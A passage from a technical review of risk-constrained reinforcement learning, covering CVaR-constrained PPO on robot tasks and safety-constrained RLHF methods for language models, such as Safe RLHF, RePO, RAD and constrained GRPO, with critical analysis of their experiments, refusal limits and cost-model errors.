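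### Experiments on navigation and speed

The experiments used PPO as the solver on tasks from Safety Gymnasium. Because the simulator is deterministic, Lee and colleagues added random noise to every action during training and evaluation. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, on an action scale from −1 to 1. They defined the tail as the worst 30% of steps (α = 0.7).

In four navigation tasks, a simple point robot had to avoid violations, each with a cost of 1. The baseline was unconstrained, risk-neutral PPO. The figures are averages over the last ten evaluation episodes.

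| Task | Training steps | Cost, PPO | Cost, Lee and colleagues | Reward, PPO | Reward, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 5 million | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 5 million | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 10 million | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 5 million | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The method eliminated the cost on every task but lost almost 90% of the reward on Button. On Push the reward rose, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that constraints can guide an agent towards better behaviour. The table gives no spread across training runs, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The robot also started every episode from the same state, which probably made it easier to avoid all violations.

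These tests provide no evidence about tail risk. The threshold was zero and the cost was always 0 or 1, so the CVaR limit banned all violations, as a limit of zero on the average cost would have done. The theory doesn't cover this setting either, because no policy can get strictly below a limit of zero. The modified cost is never below the threshold, so λ can never fall and keeps growing until the violations stop. This may help explain the low reward on Button.

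Lee and colleagues write that, of the PPO-based methods they compare, only theirs has strictly zero violations. But the results they cite for the others, from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), come from runs with a cost limit of 25, which did not require those methods to reduce the cost to zero.

Four locomotion tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d) are a better test of per-step CVaR, because speed varies continuously. Each speed limit was half the top speed that PPO reached after ten million steps, for example 3.21 for HalfCheetah and 0.74 for Hopper. In 100 episodes after training, β matched the speed that the robot exceeded in 30% of steps, as the theory predicts. The reward also became steadier during training. But the results appear only as graphs, and a correct β alone doesn't show that the average speed in the fastest 30% of steps was within the limit.

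The theory allows any number of constraints, but each experimental run imposes only one, on either violations or speed. The experiments therefore do not test how several multipliers and risk parameters would interact under this method.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes more computation than methods that ignore risk, because in principle every change to β and λ requires a new, nearly optimal policy. In the experiments, they alternated rounds of PPO updates with single steps for β and λ, and trained for 5 to 18 million steps. For the speed tasks, they set the starting β so that it could reach the speed limit during training. They tried step sizes from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ on Hopper and Walker2d, and chose 5 × 10⁻⁵, at which β and λ settled within 15 million steps. They used this step size for both β and λ, although the convergence theorem requires β to move much more slowly than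 λ when the target error is small.

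## Risk constraints in the training of language models

A language model can also be the agent in a constrained problem. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the episode ends when the answer is finished. Harm in a text can't be measured directly the way a robot's tilt can, so a second, learned model scores the answer, and that score is the cost return. The state contains everything that determines the final cost, so running totals don't need to be added to it.

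### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to earn a high reward. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harm. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers once for each quality, and marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R, and the harm rankings and safety labels trained a cost model C. Both use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people judge answer y more harmful than y′ is

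$$P(y\text{ more harmful than }y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(y)-C(y'))}} .$$

Comparisons determine only the differences between costs. The safety labels fix the zero point by pushing the costs of harmful answers above 0 and those of harmless answers below it.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead. They alternated updates of the language model with updates of a Lagrange multiplier. They cite Chow and colleagues for the formulation but don't use the CVaR limit.

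Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds and added new attack prompts from the second round on. The share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. They also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. In evaluations by GPT-4, none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the learned multiplier.

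### When harmless answers pay for harmful ones

Unlike the robot's costs, which are never negative, the cost of a harmless answer is negative and can offset the cost of a harmful one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, two answers have costs of −10 and 5. Their average, −2.5, meets a limit of 0 although the second answer is harmful. If the first cost fell to −20, the second could rise to 20 and the average would still meet the limit.

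Non-negative costs reduce the problem but don't remove it, as the erratic policy showed and as Entesari and Fazlyab prove in *Beyond Average Safety* (2026).

Peng and colleagues also started from a model that met the limit on average cost while nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under that limit did not make it safer. Their method, RePO, penalises the average of $(C)^+$, so negative costs cannot offset positive ones. This penalty is the one in the CVaR formula with β fixed at 0. With RePO, the number of unsafe answers in the training batches fell. RePO requires the average of $(C)^+$ to be zero, so a plain gradient update can never lower the multiplier, as with the zero limits of Lee and colleagues.

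### Lower costs at every quantile

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, which is the language model before reinforcement learning. They use first-order stochastic dominance. In terms of costs, a new model passes this test if none of its quantiles is higher than the same quantile of the reference. Suppose each column below covers a fifth of a model's answers, from least to most harmful:

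| Model | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| A | −8 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | −2.8 |
| B | −14 | −10 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −3.8 |

Model A passes. Spectral risks never give a quantile negative weight, so A is at least as safe as the reference under every spectrum, and nobody has to choose a spectrum in advance. Model B has the lowest average but fails because its CVaR at α = 0.8 is 9, compared with 6 for the reference.

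The test is stricter than it needs to be for this purpose. A model with costs of −5, −4, −1, 1 and 4 fails because of its least harmful fifth, even though its CVaR is below the reference's at every level. Its spectral risks are all lower too, since they are averages of CVaRs. This could matter in practice, because the least harmful fifth may consist of refusals, and a model that replaces some of them with useful, harmless answers shouldn't fail a safety test.

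### The objective that RAD optimises

Exact dominance is hard to train for, so Chittepu and colleagues relax it. Their method, RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance), maximises the expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, subject to

$$D_w(\pi)=\int_0^1 w(u)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(u)-Q_\pi(u)\big)^+\,du\ \ge\ \kappa ,$$

where $Q_\pi$ and $Q_{\text{ref}}$ are the cost quantiles of the two models, κ is the required improvement and the weights w integrate to 1.

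This integral counts only the quantiles that improve. With uniform weights, B scores (8 + 7 + 5 + 2)/5 = 4.4 and A scores 2.8. If κ = 4, B passes although its worst answers are worse than before, and A fails although it dominates the reference.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the fall in the spectral risk with weights w equals the weighted improvements minus the weighted deteriorations. The constraint therefore guarantees a fall of κ only if no quantile with positive weight gets worse. They write that the deteriorations typically approach zero as training converges, but the constraint doesn't require them to. The designer can put all the weight on the tail, which gives B a score of 0, but this still means choosing one spectrum.

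In RAD, the inner problem is to find the policy that maximises the penalised reward plus $\lambda D_w$ for a fixed multiplier λ. The outer problem is to find λ, which rises while $D_w$ is below κ. RAD has no risk parameter β, because it estimates the quantiles afresh from sampled answers. Its inner and outer problems are therefore those of an ordinary Lagrangian method, not those of SRCPO. The strong duality theorem for constraints on averages doesn't cover RAD, because quantiles are not linear in the mixture of policies.

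To update the policy, RAD gives each answer a bonus for every quantile above the answer's cost. The size of the bonus depends on how much $D_w$ would grow if that quantile fell. Entropic optimal transport, which compares two distributions by the least movement of probability needed to turn one into the other, makes $D_w$ smooth enough to differentiate.

Slightly lowering a quantile that is well above the reference leaves $D_w$ unchanged. $D_w$ therefore provides no training signal for making Model B's worst fifth slightly less harmful. This matters less if training lowers all the costs early on.

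### What RAD achieved

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements of helpfulness and harm. The reference model had an average cost of about 0, so they set κ = 10 for RAD and a limit of −10 on the average cost for Safe RLHF.

The experiments covered seven weightings, with three training runs each. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe, compared with 55% of the reference model's. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers and either selected the less harmful one or recorded a tie.

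| Weighting in RAD | Safe answers | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF | HarmBench wins and losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% | Similar | 38.0%, 39.8% |
| Around the 90% quantile | 88% | Lower | 39.6%, 31.8% |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 97% | Lower | 28.6%, 24.9% |
| Linear, 2u | 94% | Lower | 34.2%, 28.9% |
| Power, 3u² | 96% | Similar | 30.4%, 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | Similar | 28.0%, 19.9% |
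| Wang | 96% | Similar | 24.7%, 25.5% |

The power and exponential weightings look best. They gave more safe answers than Safe RLHF, did clearly better on HarmBench and were not obviously less helpful. The CVaR version gave the most safe answers but was less helpful. Its average cost was also higher than Safe RLHF's, so it reduced the risk it was trained on but not every risk in the family. Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models consistently give more safe answers, but the uniform and single-quantile versions did not, and the results for these two versions varied widely between runs.

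Safe RLHF and RAD also differ in their training algorithms, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. Safe RLHF used PPO with a critic, while RAD used a simpler policy gradient that compares two answers to the same prompt. The uniform version of RAD is a useful control for the CVaR version because it uses the same algorithm but mainly targets the average. The CVaR version's lead of 5 percentage points suggests that weighting the tail helps, although the uniform version's standard deviation was also 5 points.

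### Other work on the tail

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) made CVaR the training objective for GPT-2 and GPT-J, with no separate risk limit. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended this to one model whose risk level the user can change after training. A small network, trained together with the policy, predicts β for each prompt and risk level. The network and policy updates maximise the same objective, as in SRCPO's split into inner and outer problems, but the proof shows convergence only to a stationary point.

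On safety data, the adjustable model, with 70 million parameters, had a safety score of 8.54 in the worst fifth of answers. A model trained for exactly that level scored 8.58, and one trained for the worst 90% scored 5.57. However, adjustability added little on this task, because a fixed model trained for the worst tenth did almost as well at every level tested. Over the worst 80%, for instance, the fixed model scored 9.14 and the adjustable one 9.19. Adjustability mattered more for writing positive film reviews, where the fixed model scored 0.79 and the adjustable one 0.90 in the same comparison.

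Liu and colleagues calculate a CVaR for each prompt and average the results. This can understate the risk over all answers if some prompts are much more dangerous than others. A critic that averages over starting states has the same problem. RAD avoids this error by pooling the answers to all prompts.

Entesari and Fazlyab do impose a limit, in supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They want at most 5% of safety examples to get worse by more than 0.1, where Δ is the drop in the log-probability of the safe answer since before fine-tuning. A hard count has no useful gradient, so they require

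$$\text{average of }\max\big(0,\ 1+10(\Delta-0.1)\big)\le 0.05 .$$

The expression inside the maximum is 10Δ, so the condition is the same as $20\,\mathbb{E}[(\Delta)^+]\le 0.1$, which is the sub-risk limit for CVaR at α = 0.95 with β = 0 and a threshold of 0.1. The method in effect solves an inner problem for one fixed β. Like CPO, it recalculates the multiplier at every step to make the smallest change to the fine-tuning gradient that satisfies the linearised limit.

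Tests of the limit used fine-tuning data in which 500 of the 1,000 examples were harmful. Before fine-tuning on school maths problems, Qwen-3.5-4B gave 35.0% harmful answers and had 17.0% accuracy on the maths. Fine-tuning without the limit raised these figures to 63.7% and 63.3%, while fine-tuning with it gave 36.0% and 26.7%. On sentiment classification, the limit cut harmful answers from 54.6% to 34.0% and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

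With Llama-3.1-8B, 78% to 79% of answers remained harmful, because 78.6% of the starting model's answers were already harmful and a limit set relative to a reference model preserves that model's faults. Dominance constraints have the same weakness, which RAD's κ only partly offsets.

### Separate limits on harm and refusal

A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing every prompt, but it would then be useless, so some methods also limit refusals. These methods often build on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

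Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the reward is 1 − p, where p is the probability that an answer is harmful, and a penalty of λp is subtracted from it. With λ = 0, two answers with p = 0.2 and p = 0.6 score 0.8 and 0.4. With λ = 4, they score 0 and −2. Standardising either pair gives 1 and −1, so the larger multiplier has no effect. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that with several constraints, changing one multiplier also shifts the relative weights of the others. They standardise the reward and each cost separately before weighting them, and report better adherence to the limits in a grid world, simulated driving and mathematical reasoning.

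Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, applied this to a model that reads images and text. One limit capped harmful help at 10% of harmful requests, and the other capped refusals at 10% of harmless ones. Each limit had its own multiplier. With both limits and a corrected scorer, harmful answers on unseen prompts fell from 8.9% under standard GRPO to 4.8%, averaged over three runs. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on a test of 100 queries.

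These limits apply to rates, so a mildly harmful answer counts the same as a disastrous one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) likewise gives each constrained objective its own multiplier and limits expected scores.

### Errors in the cost model

All these limits apply to a learned score. Han works out how scoring errors affect limits on averages. If the scorer's mean is too high by b, a multiplier that settles between its bounds limits the true mean to ε − b instead of ε. Han's uncorrected scorer estimated refusals at 18% when the true rate was 2%, so the 10% limit became −6%, which no model can meet. The refusal multiplier kept rising and counteracted the limit on harm, and harmful answers fell only to 7.6%. Underestimating harm is more dangerous because, with b = −0.03, a 10% limit permits a true rate of 13%.

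Errors in the cost model's scores for the worst answers affect a CVaR constraint more than a constraint on the average cost. If the model understates the cost of the worst 1% of answers by 10, and those answers still rank as the worst, the estimated average cost is too low by 0.1. The estimated CVaR is too low by 1 at α = 0.9 and by 10 at α = 0.99.

The Bradley–Terry model makes this kind of error likely. A cost difference of 5 implies that people choose the more harmful answer 99.3% of the time, so comparisons barely distinguish a catastrophe that should be 50 points higher from one that should be 5 points higher. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that such models learn the order of costs but understate heavy tails, so a broken limit can appear satisfied. Their training loss pushes the costs of unsafe examples above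 a positive margin instead of just above zero. They prove that this makes the upper tail heavier, and it improved safety on standard control benchmarks, though they did not test language models. The margin raises the costs of unsafe examples in general but adds no information about which ones are catastrophic.

Han instead corrects the scores with about 200 human-checkable labels per question, which a separate language model provides. That may be enough to estimate an average, but only about two of 200 answers fall in the worst 1%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) seeks a statistical guarantee that the expected-cost limit holds. Such a guarantee covers sampling error but does not cover errors in the cost model.

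Exact dominance has an advantage here because it depends only on the order of costs, whereas RAD's κ depends on the size of the scores. If the cost model compresses the tail but ranks all answers correctly, a language model that dominates the reference by score also dominates it by true harm.

Ranking errors are common too. The cost models of Dai and colleagues matched human rankings in 70% to 76% of test pairs, although the crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 67% of the time. If a cost model rates an answer containing an unfamiliar kind of harm as very safe, that answer falls in the first fifth of the table, and RAD can count it as an improvement.
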